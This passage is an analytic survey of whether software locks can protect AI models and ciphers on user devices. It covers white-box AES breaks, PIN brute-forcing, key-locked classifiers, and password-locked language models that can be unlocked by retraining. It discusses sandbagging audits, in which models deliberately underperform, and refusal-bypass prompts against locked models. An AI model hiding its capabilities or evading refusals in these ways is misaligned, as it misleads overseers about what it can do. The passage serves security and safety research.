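In the WhibOx (2017) contest, an entry that lasted n days earned n(n+1)/2 points, so the winner's 406 points correspond to 28 days. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) reports that only 13 of the 94 entries lasted more than a day and that DCA could break most of them. Teuwen, one of the inventors of DCA, wrote in a talk that he was "genuinely surprised" by how many fell to such simple attacks. One team entered a form of indistinguishability obfuscation with weakened parameters,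 and its 36 points correspond to eight days.

The winning entry, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, took much more work. Its defence was masking, another technique from smartcards. The designer splits each sensitive bit x into n random-looking shares,

x = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ

and the program computes on the shares without ever joining them. On a smartcard, measurement noise makes the attack exponentially harder as n grows. A white-box attacker reads every value exactly, so he can find the right combination by solving linear equations, at a cost that does not depend on n. Goubin, Rivain and two colleagues broke the winner this way after a good deal of reverse engineering.

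Biryukov and Udovenko then proposed a nonlinear kind of masking, such as

x = ab ⊕ c

where a and b are random bits. The linear equations no longer have a solution. However, the product ab is 0 three-quarters of the time, so c equals x three-quarters of the time, and DCA works again. They suggested combining both kinds of masking, and all three survivors of the 2019 contest were their entries, with a shuffled order of operations and more obfuscation on top. Goubin and colleagues broke all three within days or weeks of the deadline, by tracing which values in the program depend on which others and so narrowing down where the shares were.

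WhibOx (2019) also offered bonus points to anyone who could decrypt messages with an encryption program, even without extracting its key. Nobody found this easier than a complete break, since every successful decryption came after one.

For the last two contests the organisers switched to ECDSA, a standard method for digital signatures, on which there was almost no white-box literature. Every ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, and someone who knows that number can compute the key. The attacker controls the device and can make its random source repeat its output, so the program has to derive the number from the message instead. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, found that 72% of the 2021 entries did this badly enough for an automated attack to succeed. In 32% of the entries, logging the values that the program passed to a standard arithmetic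 library exposed the key. One of the 37 attacking teams broke 92 of the 97 entries.

Designers did somewhat better in 2024, though under looser limits. WhibOx's *Competition Rules* allowed programs of 50 MB and ten seconds per signature, up from 20 MB and three seconds. A team made up mostly of staff from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, broke 46 of the 47 entries. The remaining entry was the team's own, which the rules barred it from attacking (WhibOx, 2024). A team from the security company IDEMIA broke that entry.

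These 265 entries are weaker evidence than 265 serious designs would be, because anyone could take part and many entries were plainly weak. The size and time limits also excluded heavier protection, and commercial products usually surround the cipher with further defences. The best entries are more informative because specialists built them with the latest published countermeasures, and other specialists still broke them in days or weeks.

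### Fault attacks and newer designs

Recent work has moved towards fault attacks, in which the attacker changes a value while the program runs and learns from the wrong output. On a smartcard this takes a laser or a voltage glitch, but a white-box attacker only has to edit memory. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, another report on the 2021 contest, describes signature programs as especially susceptible.

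Defences have mostly covered one type of attack at a time. In 2021, Biryukov and Udovenko proved in *Dummy Shuffling against Algebraic Attacks in White-box Implementations* that mixing real operations with dummy ones stops attacks based on linear equations, and on equations of any higher degree chosen in advance. Their proof doesn't cover fault attacks or attackers who analyse the program's structure. Charlès and Udovenko have since proposed a common standard. They treat a countermeasure as an encryption scheme and relate its resistance to recording attacks and to fault attacks to two textbook definitions of secure encryption. They also present new fault attacks. They think a countermeasure built with existing tools could plausibly meet the standard, but that none clearly does yet.

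Shi and colleagues offer a new AES design along with their survey. They argue that earlier designers protected each table separately and left the boundaries between steps visible, so attackers could isolate a step and analyse it. Their design leaves part of each step's work to the next one. They conclude from their analysis that it resists the known attacks, but acknowledge that no white-box scheme of this kind has a formal security proof. The designers of the eleven broken schemes made similar arguments, so the new one needs a few years of outside attack before anyone relies on it.

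The white-box cipher would also be slow for a language model. The optimised version encrypts at most 3.29 MB per second on the tested platforms. At that rate, a 2.54 GB model file would take about 13 minutes. A developer could use the white-box cipher only to decrypt a second key, then decrypt the model with ordinary AES, but the device holder could then read the second key from memory.

### Ciphers that are too big to steal quickly

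One family of white-box ciphers has a better record because its designers stopped trying to protect AES and aimed for a weaker form of security. In *White-box Cryptography Revisited* (2015), Bogdanov and Isobe proposed SPACE, a cipher built around a large table. The designer fills the table with outputs of an ordinary cipher such as AES under a secret key, and SPACE uses the entries as its building blocks. An attacker who reads the whole table sees many inputs and outputs of AES but none of its internal steps, so extracting the key would require breaking AES in the normal black-box setting, which nobody can do.

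The attacker doesn't need the key, though. The table is enough to encrypt and decrypt everything, so it works as a very large equivalent key. Bogdanov and Isobe accept this and try to make the table hard to steal. They call an implementation (M, Z)-space hard if an attacker who has less than M of its code cannot process a random message correctly with probability above 2^−Z. Versions of SPACE range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes. Anyone with the secret key, which is only a few bytes, could regenerate the table, but there is no known way to compress the table without the key.

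This helps against malware that has to send the table out over a slow or monitored connection. Shi and colleagues classify it as "weak" white-box cryptography because it assumes an attacker who can't take everything. That assumption fails for the phone's owner, who already has the file, and people routinely download language models as large as the bigger SPACE tables.

A custom design does not guarantee a cipher's security. ASASA, an earlier family that hid its structure under alternating secret layers, was soon broken by attacks that separated the layers. SPACE avoids this by basing its security on AES, but it is vulnerable to tampering. *On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers* (Alam, Chakraborti et al., 2026) considers an attacker who can't copy the cipher's table but can overwrite up to a quarter of its entries. This attacker could make SPACE and a similar cipher, Galaxy,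 produce ciphertexts that he can decrypt with probability 2^−8 (one in 256). A third cipher, WEM, remained highly secure. The attack does not recover the key and matters mainly for users whose devices are infected.

### AES inside a neural network

All these programs are made of tables and code. A key might be harder to find among the weights of a neural network. In *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration*, Campbell (2026) constructed a 30-layer network that computes AES-128 exactly, using the common ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, x). It matched a reference version of AES on 10,000 random pairs of key and message. The smallest form has about 6.7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as a model with 7 billion.

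To combine a bit p with a key bit k, the network computes

y = (1 − 2k)p + k

If k is 0, the result is p; if k is 1, it is the flipped bit, 1 − p. The key bit therefore appears openly as the layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its result. AES-128 derives eleven round keys from the main key, and the biases of eleven particular layers contain all eleven. Campbell recovers them by reading the biases, without any cryptanalysis. Someone who knows how the network works can also run it to encrypt under the hidden key, which is code lifting again.

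So turning a program into weights does not by itself hide a secret. But Campbell built his network by hand, and it is still a cipher in every respect that matters to an attacker. He doesn't claim that training would produce such a structure, and he notes that fine-tuning the layers that hold the key would damage it.

Networks also give attackers a new opening because they accept any number as input, whereas an AES program accepts only bits. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, sent fractional values to straightforward network versions of AES-128 and recovered key material in every trial, without looking at the weights. They then designed a protective construction and gave a proof that it is secure. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found that the proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers have to round. With 128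 chosen inputs, they recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 in all four number formats they tried. They propose a fix for that attack, but it is still unknown whether the whole construction can be proved secure on real hardware. Even if that assumption held, the original proof covers only attackers who just send inputs, so it does not show that a key is safe from someone who reads the weights.

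### How much of the record applies to a locked model

The record applies directly to one design, in which an app carries the key to its encrypted weights and relies on a white-box version of AES to hide it. The contest entrants attacked this same problem, so the developer should expect a capable attacker to extract the key, perhaps within days.

The eleven broken AES schemes show that local encodings and masks do not protect a standard cipher from someone who can watch it run. A general rule that software locks always fail would need more support, because the schemes resemble one another and most descend from the 2002 design, so they are not independent trials. They are also poor evidence about a lock that works on a different principle.

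Much of the attackers' success came from knowing the algorithm. AES is public and only the key is secret, so an attacker can guess a small piece of the key, predict an intermediate value from it, and check the prediction. When a password is trained into a model, nobody has a specification of what the unlocked weights compute, and there is no small piece of a key to guess and confirm. The device holder can instead ask the model medical questions and see whether its answers improve.

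Exact arithmetic also helped the attackers. A correct guess about AES matches the recording bit for bit, so it stands out among thousands of wrong ones. A language model's behaviour is spread over many approximate numbers, which probably makes it harder to locate precisely. But an attacker doesn't have to find every weight involved in a lock if disturbing some of them restores most of the ability.

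DCA also needs a program that uses its key on every run, whereas the user supplies a PIN. Someone without the PIN can record only locked runs, and if the weights are encrypted, those runs contain no trace of the strong model. A password-locked model still contains the ability, but attacks on white-box ciphers don't show how hard it is to elicit. Researchers have tested that directly on networks, and others have broken schemes that scramble a network's weights. Both lines of work are better evidence than an analogy with AES.

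Designers of white-box ciphers repeatedly showed that a scheme resisted every attack they knew, and someone else then found one they hadn't considered that took little effort. El Feghali and colleagues' keyed weights are like a new white-box cipher in its first year. Their resistance to the attacks tried so far is some evidence that they are secure, but the evidence would be stronger if they also withstood a few years of attempts by people who want to break the lock.

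## Encrypted weights and the length of a PIN

Encrypting the weight file is the only kind of lock that lets a developer use a standard cipher as its designers intended. The developer generates a random 128-bit key, encrypts the strong model's weights with AES and ships the result without the key. The download also has to include an unencrypted weaker model for the locked mode, because the strong model can't run until its weights are decrypted.

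White-box results don't apply to the encrypted part until someone unlocks it, because no program on the phone is computing with the key before then. The device holder has only ciphertext, and AES is designed to withstand attackers who have that, so he must either break AES or get the key.

If a server sends the key only to paying customers, someone who never paid has no key to extract. An offline lock has to compute the key from something the user types, and a PIN is short enough for an attacker to try every possibility.

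### Guessing against a copied file

Current NIST guidance treats a PIN as a password made of digits. Four digits are enough for a bank card because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong entries. An app may also count wrong entries, but the device holder can copy the encrypted file and try PINs on it without the app. This is called offline guessing, and no server or chip limits the attempts. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2010), in *Recommendation for Password-Based Key Derivation*, tell designers to assume that attackers can do this. The attacker may have a much more powerful computer than the user's and can divide the guesses among many machines.

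Suppose that each guess takes one second. These are the times needed to try every possible value:

| Secret | Possible values | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit PIN | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| 6-digit PIN | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |
| 12 random digits | 10^12 | about 32,000 years | about 32 years |
| random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^31 years | about 10^28 years |

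On average, the attacker finds the right PIN after trying half the possible values. He may need much less time if customers choose their own PINs, because many people pick sequences or dates and he can try those first. A PIN the developer generates at random avoids this problem but is just as short.

A billion machines, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about 11 trillion years to try every possible value of the random key. A PIN would need 39 random digits to be as hard to guess.

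### Key stretching

One second is a long time for a computer to test one PIN. Designers create the delay deliberately through key stretching, which makes the step from PIN to key slow. The method that Sönmez Turan and colleagues approve, PBKDF2, repeats a keyed hash function called HMAC many times. For a key no longer than one hash output, the calculation is:

U₀ = salt ‖ 1

Uⱼ = HMAC(PIN, Uⱼ₋₁), for j = 1 to C

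key = U₁ ⊕ U₂ ⊕ … ⊕ U_C

The file stores the random salt openly, as in a digital locker. The symbol ‖ joins two strings. Each round uses the result of the previous one, so nobody can skip rounds. If the PIN has t bits of uncertainty, stretching with C rounds raises the number of operations needed to try every PIN from 2^t to C × 2^t. Sönmez Turan and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 rounds and suggest that 10 million may suit especially critical keys. With 10 million rounds, trying every six-digit PIN takes 10^13 operations, or about 2^43.

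C can't be too large, because the customer has to do the calculation too. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give the example of a laptop with an encrypted disk, which takes at least thirty seconds to start, so one more second hardly matters. For a file that someone opens many times an hour, they advise adding no more than a quarter of a second. Loading a language model of several gigabytes is probably closer to the laptop case, so a delay of about a second seems realistic.

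A larger C slows the customer and the attacker by the same factor, so guessing a six-digit PIN always takes at most a million times the customer's work. Making the PIN as hard to guess as a random 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^32 rounds. On a phone that ran 10 million rounds a second, the customer would wait roughly 10^18 years for the model to open.

A one-second delay on the phone may also be much shorter on the attacker's hardware, in which case an attack would take less time than the table shows. The recommended numbers of rounds date from 2010, and NIST has been planning since 2023 to revise the guidance by Sönmez Turan and colleagues.

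Deriving a longer key from a six-digit PIN doesn't make the PIN harder to guess. PBKDF2 can turn the PIN into a random-looking key of 128 or 256 bits, but the same PIN and salt always give the same key. For a given salt, the million possible PINs therefore produce at most a million keys, and an attacker only has to try those, out of about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. A developer who advertises 256-bit encryption may be describing the cipher accurately, but the PIN still limits the protection it provides.

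Encrypting the weights under a truly random key doesn't solve the problem if the PIN protects that key. Sönmez Turan and colleagues describe this arrangement, which lets the customer change the PIN without the app having to re-encrypt gigabytes of weights, because it only re-encrypts the short random key. The app can also detect a wrong PIN immediately, without decrypting the whole file, but so can an attacker who is guessing PINs. Changing the PIN doesn't protect copies made earlier, which still open with the old one.

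Salt protects encrypted weights less than it protects stored passwords. It stops an attacker from computing the likely keys once and reusing them against many victims, but if every customer's file contains the same model, the attacker only needs to open one file.

### Encryption that weakens later

With a long random key, the lock's security depends on the cipher, which has to remain unbroken for as long as the capability is worth having. If researchers find a weakness, the developer can encrypt future downloads differently but can't recall the copies that people already have.

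Governments face the same problem with intercepted messages. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Martin notes that some data collected today could still be damaging if decrypted a decade from now. Most locked models will probably lose their value sooner, because freely available models will catch up with them. But if the developer locked a capability because it was dangerous, it may still be dangerous in ten years.

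AES has been a standard since 2001, and cryptographers have studied it more than almost any other cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a better attack on AES-128 shortened from ten rounds to seven. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found it almost entirely on its own. One stage of an earlier attack tried all 256 possible values of a key byte and looked each one up in a very large table. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together with other improvements it makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. A walkthrough of the result, *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, puts the work at 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 encryptions, down from 2^99.

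This does not threaten an encrypted model. The full ten-round cipher is unaffected, and even the seven-round attack needs 2^105 blocks of data that the attacker chose and someone else encrypted under the secret key. Just transmitting that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The phone's owner has only a 2.54 GB file, which contains about 2^27 blocks. He chose none of them, and nobody will encrypt more for him under the same key.

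The result matters more as a sign of how quickly estimates of a cipher's strength can now change. The model improved on a long series of expert papers in about a week. It had more success with HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, it found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. A developer encrypting a file that will circulate for years has good reason to choose AES over a newer or home-made cipher.

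Less is known about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI write that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the affected standards are still unnamed and that it is unclear whether the findings weaken or completely break them.

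The companies advise moving to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key cryptography (used to agree on keys and sign messages) but not AES. The flaws are therefore probably in public-key methods, although neither company has confirmed this. If so, they would not help anyone open a file that relies only on AES and a typed secret. They could matter for an app that fetches its key from a server, because an eavesdropper who recorded the exchange might later recover the key.

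### The holder who has the PIN

Even a strong cipher doesn't stop a customer who can unlock the file from copying the weights, because an app normally keeps them decrypted in memory for the whole session.

The app could instead decrypt one layer of the network at a time and erase it after use, but every layer would still pass through memory, where the customer could save it. Alternatively, the app could keep the weights in an encoded form that the processor can use directly, as white-box designers do with their tables. The encoded weights would then be a working model that the customer could copy. Usable weights, or something equivalent to them, have to exist somewhere while the model runs. If they are on an ordinary phone, the white-box attack model applies, and the customer doesn't need to extract a key.

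A single customer is therefore enough to defeat the lock for everyone, and the developer can't disable an unlocked copy by changing the PIN.

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) makes the same point about software product keys. Even if nobody bypasses the key check, the model stays in memory once unlocked, and a thief can easily take it from there. *Deep-Lock* tries to avoid this by requiring the key for every query.

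### Classifiers that need a key for every query

Deep-Lock was one of several designs from around 2020 in which a network requires a key to operate normally. Researchers tested them on image classifiers far smaller than a language model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Deep-Lock encrypts each parameter wᵢ of a trained network separately:

w′ᵢ = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]

S is the public substitution table from AES, and the AES key schedule expands one short master key into the values kᵢ. The user supplies the master key with each query, and the program decrypts the parameters and makes its prediction. Alam and Mukhopadhyay locked three classifiers, the largest with about 1.25 million parameters. The classifiers kept their accuracy with the right key but did no better than chance, on average, with 100 randomly chosen wrong keys.

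They also tested an attacker who has the locked network and 10% of the original training data and tries to retrain the network without the key. Accuracy never rose above chance. HPNN, a scheme that used special hardware and built the key into the network during training, had been much weaker against the same kind of attack. Its designers retrained a locked network to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

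These figures are hard to interpret because Alam and Mukhopadhyay don't report a control, such as the accuracy of a new network trained on the same 10% of the data. If that network did about as well as the retrained HPNN network, the attacker gained nothing from the locked weights. In the Deep-Lock case, a new network would almost certainly beat chance, so the failed retraining shows that encrypted weights are a bad starting point, but it doesn't show that the attacker can't get a working classifier.

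Deep-Lock also can't rely on AES's security record, because its formula covers only the first two steps of a single AES round. Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested wrong keys and retraining, but did not report any cryptanalysis of the construction or prove it secure.

Asking for the key at every query doesn't stop a paying customer from copying the weights either. Deep-Lock decrypts all the parameters before it makes a prediction. Alam and Mukhopadhyay write that it never leaves the unlocked model in memory, but the plain weights are there during each query, though not for the whole session. That gives someone who can pause the program and read its memory enough time to copy them. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything except the key, so it doesn't consider a customer who has the key. For devices, it suggests keeping the key in a trusted platform module, a security chip that it assumes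 the attacker can't read. This would hide the key but not the weights decrypted with it.

### Keys in the input

Other designers left the weights readable and applied the key to the images. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, divided each image into small blocks, shuffled the pixel values in each block with a secret key, and trained a classifier on the shuffled images, so that it needs images shuffled in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the version with the smallest blocks scored 94.70% with the right key and 25.84% with a wrong one, against 95.45% for an ordinary classifier. The three protected versions reached only 40% to 46% when an attacker retrained them on 1,000 images with his own key.

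This lock worked less well on larger images. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in *IDEA* and tested it on ImageNet-10, a set of photographs 224 pixels wide. The protected classifiers recognised between 49% and 58% of unshuffled photographs, so someone without the key still had a fairly useful classifier. Shuffling pixels within small blocks probably leaves too much of a large photograph intact.

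Xu and colleagues also describe weaknesses in three other designs from the same period. The first gave wrong answers according to a fixed rule, which let an observer work out the right ones. The second used a key pattern that was visible in the image. The third depended on special layers that other researchers had already replaced.

The IDEA scheme hides the key in the image as changes too faint to see. Three networks are trained first. One classifies images that carry the right key, and the other two give random answers, one for images with no key and one for images with a wrong key. A final network then learns to imitate all three. On ImageNet-10, one such network had an accuracy of 89.31% with the key and 10.35% without it, about chance for ten categories.

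Retraining on up to 20% of the original data left IDEA's accuracy on images without a key well below that of an unprotected classifier. A simpler version was easier to retrain. It had learned to match only the final answers of the three networks, and its early layers still processed images much the same way with or without the key. Most of the ability was still in place, so retraining mainly had to correct the last layers. The full version avoids this by also training the inner layers to respond differently without the key.

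Unlike a cipher, IDEA can still work fairly well with a nearly correct key. In the ImageNet-10 test, which used 1,024-bit keys, one wrong bit reduced accuracy by only about 4%, while thirteen reduced it by more than 40%. The classifiers for smaller images, which used 256-bit keys, lost much more accuracy from a single wrong bit, and with three wrong bits none scored above 21%.

If a model's output improves gradually as the key gets closer to correct, an attacker could use that improvement to guide his guesses. AprilPyone and Kiya had already noted that an attacker might improve a key for their own scheme by watching the accuracy, and had left the problem to future work. For IDEA, the danger looks small when the key is random, because a random guess at a 1,024-bit key gets about 512 bits wrong, far outside the range where the published tests found a useful signal. Xu and colleagues conclude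 that trying all the keys is infeasible. The same question about partly correct keys applies to El Feghali and colleagues' keyed language models.

That conclusion depends on how the owner chooses the key. Xu and colleagues used random keys in their experiments, but in their design half of the key encodes the owner's identity and the other half the customer's. A key made from two names could have far fewer plausible values than 2^1024, just as a long key made from a PIN does.

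IDEA does not stop a customer from giving away the model together with the key, but it makes the leak traceable. Each customer gets a separately trained network with a different key, and the owner can test a suspected copy by sending it images that carry each recorded key in turn. The key that makes the copy work identifies the customer who leaked it. This may deter a customer who has signed a contract, but the copy still works after the owner traces it.

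## Experiments on passwords trained into a model

An encrypted file keeps the strong model from the device holder until someone supplies the key. With a password-locked model, the device holder already has the strong model, in the same weights that produce the weaker answers, and the lock relies on training to keep it from being used without the password. Researchers have tested how well this training works on real language models.

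### A lock made of examples

Greenblatt and colleagues created the lock solely by training the model to imitate examples of a weak model's answers to prompts without the password and a strong model's answers to prompts with it. The usual password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a different phrase or code instead, so the model also learned to ignore wrong passwords.

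The file contains no copy of the password, but an attacker might be able to work it out from the weights. The strong ability that the password unlocks stays in the weights because half of the training examples require it.

### One demonstration was often enough

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four realistic tasks, then retrained them without the password on examples of good answers, which they call demonstrations.

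| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Problems | Source of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | 3,837 | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia 1B | 12,500 | GPT-4 |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | 3,726 | reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | 15,439 | correct answers |

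The experiments used separate problems for locking, retraining and testing, so a retrained model could not score well by memorizing answers. The locked model's scores with and without the password served as the ceiling and floor for the retrained model's score.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, but multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. The correct choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model what kind of answer to give at every step.

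Retraining a model in one subject area could also unlock others. In one test, each area had its own password, and the researchers retrained the model on demonstrations from only one area. Performance in the other areas usually rose about as much as it did with demonstrations from every area, although results on the multiple-choice questions varied by subject. The same happened between coding and mathematics. These models were less well locked before retraining, which may have helped the effect spread. Even so, a developer who sells several skills under separate PINs can't assume that if someone recovers one skill, the others will stay locked.

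The researchers also tested whether the locks failed because they had been added to finished models, where fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes. They trained small models of 18 million parameters from scratch on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits. In locked mode, the models skipped half of the 32 functions. Models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but a small number of demonstrations was still enough.

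Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, obtained a similar result with models ten times larger. They locked two versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both. Unlocking spread less from one task to another. One of the two models underperformed only on a set of security puzzles, and demonstrations of other tasks did not unlock it.

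### Where recovery fell short

Explaining errors in code was the exception among the long-answer tasks, because retraining on the reference explanations left the model well below its score with the password, however many examples were used. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used explanations from their own strong model, the retrained model scored nearly as well as it did with the password. The reference explanations were probably hard for the locked model to imitate, so the shortfall was due more to the choice of demonstrations than to the strength of the lock.

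Poor demonstrations also limited recovery. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed far below their ceiling.

The researchers then considered someone who has no good answers to copy but can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That person can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training reinforces its successes. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining errors. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any successes to reinforce. When the locked model produced only random text, there were no successes to reinforce.

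How much this protects a developer depends on the capability. Good answers to medical questions are easy to find in textbooks or get from other models, so the locked medical assistant is close to the worst case. A skill that nobody outside the company can demonstrate would be harder to recover, especially if its results were hard to check.

These findings may not extend to every trained lock. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that resist retraining, and they had trained the strong behaviour specifically for each task, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. Their results show that the basic method fails, and a developer who claims to have a stronger version would need to test it against retraining.

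### Recovery without the password

The retraining results show a more serious weakness in password-locked models than key extraction would, because the attacker never needs the password. Making the password longer or hiding it perfectly in the weights does not prevent this attack.

This conclusion comes from retraining a model in the ordinary way and measuring its answers, and it does not depend on white-box cryptography. Nobody in these experiments recorded intermediate values, solved for hidden encodings or used a theorem about obfuscation. The two fields share only the assumption that the attacker has the file and can change it.

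That assumption is essential because someone who can only send prompts to a model on a company's server cannot retrain it, unless the company sells retraining as a service.

### SudoLM and Locket

Later designs used password-locked models as a product feature rather than an auditing tool. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a single model that gives restricted answers only to users, such as licensed doctors, who have a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. Without it, the model refuses restricted questions instead of answering them badly.

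The experiments used three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One experiment restricted medical questions, using about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum. The version based on Llama 3 separated permitted from forbidden requests with 99.8% accuracy, and its scores on general tests fell only slightly. A second experiment used biographies of fictitious authors, and access control was less accurate, at 95% to 98%.

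The medical test also shows that a lock may protect little when the base model is public. GPT-4 graded the medical answers and gave the Llama 3 version 92.5 with the key, while the original Llama 3, which anyone could download, scored 81.2. A user without the key could get most of the medical ability from the original. The invented biographies are a better test of a secret, because the original model could not have been trained on them.

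Liu and colleagues tested security only against guessing. They tried random keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length, and every model refused every restricted question. They conclude that bypassing the control without the key is nearly impossible. This is reasonable for guessing, because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 2^150 possible ten-token keys, more than there are AES-128 keys. But a random guess shares almost nothing with the real key, so the test provides little evidence about keys that are nearly right. It also didn't cover retraining, which had worked against Greenblatt and colleagues' models without any guessing.

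*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for companies that serve a chatbot over the internet and want to charge separately for features such as mathematics or database queries. It uses no password, because the company already knows which customer is asking. For each feature the customer hasn't paid for, the company's server attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. Each adapter is under 2% of the size of the model and takes about a second to attach.

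In tests on four features, Locket refused all ordinary requests for locked features, and performance on the unlocked ones dropped by at most 7%. The researchers also used prompts designed to get around refusals to compare Locket with a password lock that refuses requests in the same way. The strongest automated attack succeeded 68% to 97% of the time against the password-locked models and 3% to 5% of the time against Locket. Any response without a refusal phrase such as "sorry" counted as a success, so these figures don't measure the quality of the answers. They suggest that a simple password lock can fail even when the attacker cannot change the weights.

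Locket depends on the weights staying on the company's server. The paper limits its claims to attackers who reach the model through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send it requests. It acknowledges that an attacker who has the weights can reactivate locked features by fine-tuning. Locket would be even weaker on a phone because its adapters sit on top of a complete, unlocked model. Someone who controlled the software could run the model without the adapters, just as they could skip a PIN check in the surrounding app.

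### Revealing a skill or teaching it again

Retraining can teach a model new skills as well as recover hidden ones. If a locked medical assistant improves after retraining on medical answers, the attacker may have done either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that the skill was already there, since good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself.

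Taylor and colleagues had this problem, because their retraining also raised the scores of some models that had no lock, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. Several models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because their opponent always played the same way and they only had to repeat the moves they had seen. On the security puzzles, retraining raised the locked model's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from retraining probably had nothing to do with the lock.

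The starting score can't separate the two cases, because a hidden skill and a missing one look the same from outside. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training puts into the model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

The first term goes through the n training examples in order and adds up ℓ, the number of bits needed to encode each correct answer yᵢ using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. This number is close to zero when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. L(θ*) is the average number of bits needed for a new example after training, so the second term subtracts what the finished model still can't predict. The difference is the useful information that the weights absorbed.

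A model may need very little data to recover a hidden skill, but it has to learn a missing one from the examples. One programming solution is far too short to contain a general ability to program, so recovery from a single demonstration is strong evidence that the skill was already there. It isn't proof, because Donoway and colleagues also show that one example can sometimes determine much of a simple rule, as it did in noughts and crosses. Their analysis uses mathematics and toy models, and they did not apply it to locked language models.

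In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used a neater test for separate facts. They applied methods meant to make a model forget, divided the forgotten facts into two groups, retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. The facts were independent, so knowing the year of one event would not help in guessing the year of another. A model that had never learned either group should therefore not improve on the second, so if a model does improve, its weights must still have contained those facts.

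In each test, the researchers retrained Llama 3 on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. Accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training returned to at least 88% of what the same retraining gave a model that had never been made to forget, so all three forgetting methods had mostly hidden this knowledge rather than removed it. For random birthdays that the researchers had added later by fine-tuning, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, which suggests that facts added late are easier to remove.

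This test does not carry over easily to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which nobody can divide into two halves so independent that practising one does not help with the other. They also point out that relearning speed alone is hard to interpret because there is no baseline for how fast is too fast.

The remaining option is to compare the locked model with a similar model that never had the skill. An experimenter retrains both models in exactly the same way and subtracts the second model's improvement from the locked model's. Without this comparison, a high score after heavy retraining is weak evidence that a lock failed, and a low score after light retraining is weak evidence that it held. The retraining results for encrypted image classifiers were hard to interpret because they lacked this comparison.

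Greenblatt and colleagues had no exact twin of this kind, but other features of their experiment provide much of the same evidence. They used the password to measure how well each model could perform, and retraining on very few examples brought it close to that level. Their weak models were also a rough control, because these smaller models had been trained on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems and were still weak. On two of the four tasks, retraining a locked model on the weak model's answers raised the locked model's score slightly, although those answers could hardly have taught it to do better. Together, these results make it very likely that retraining mostly revealed skills already in the weights.

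### Leaving the material out

If hidden skills are this easy to bring back, a developer might prefer a model that never learned them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by removing text from the data before training. It focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured the model's knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on related topics.

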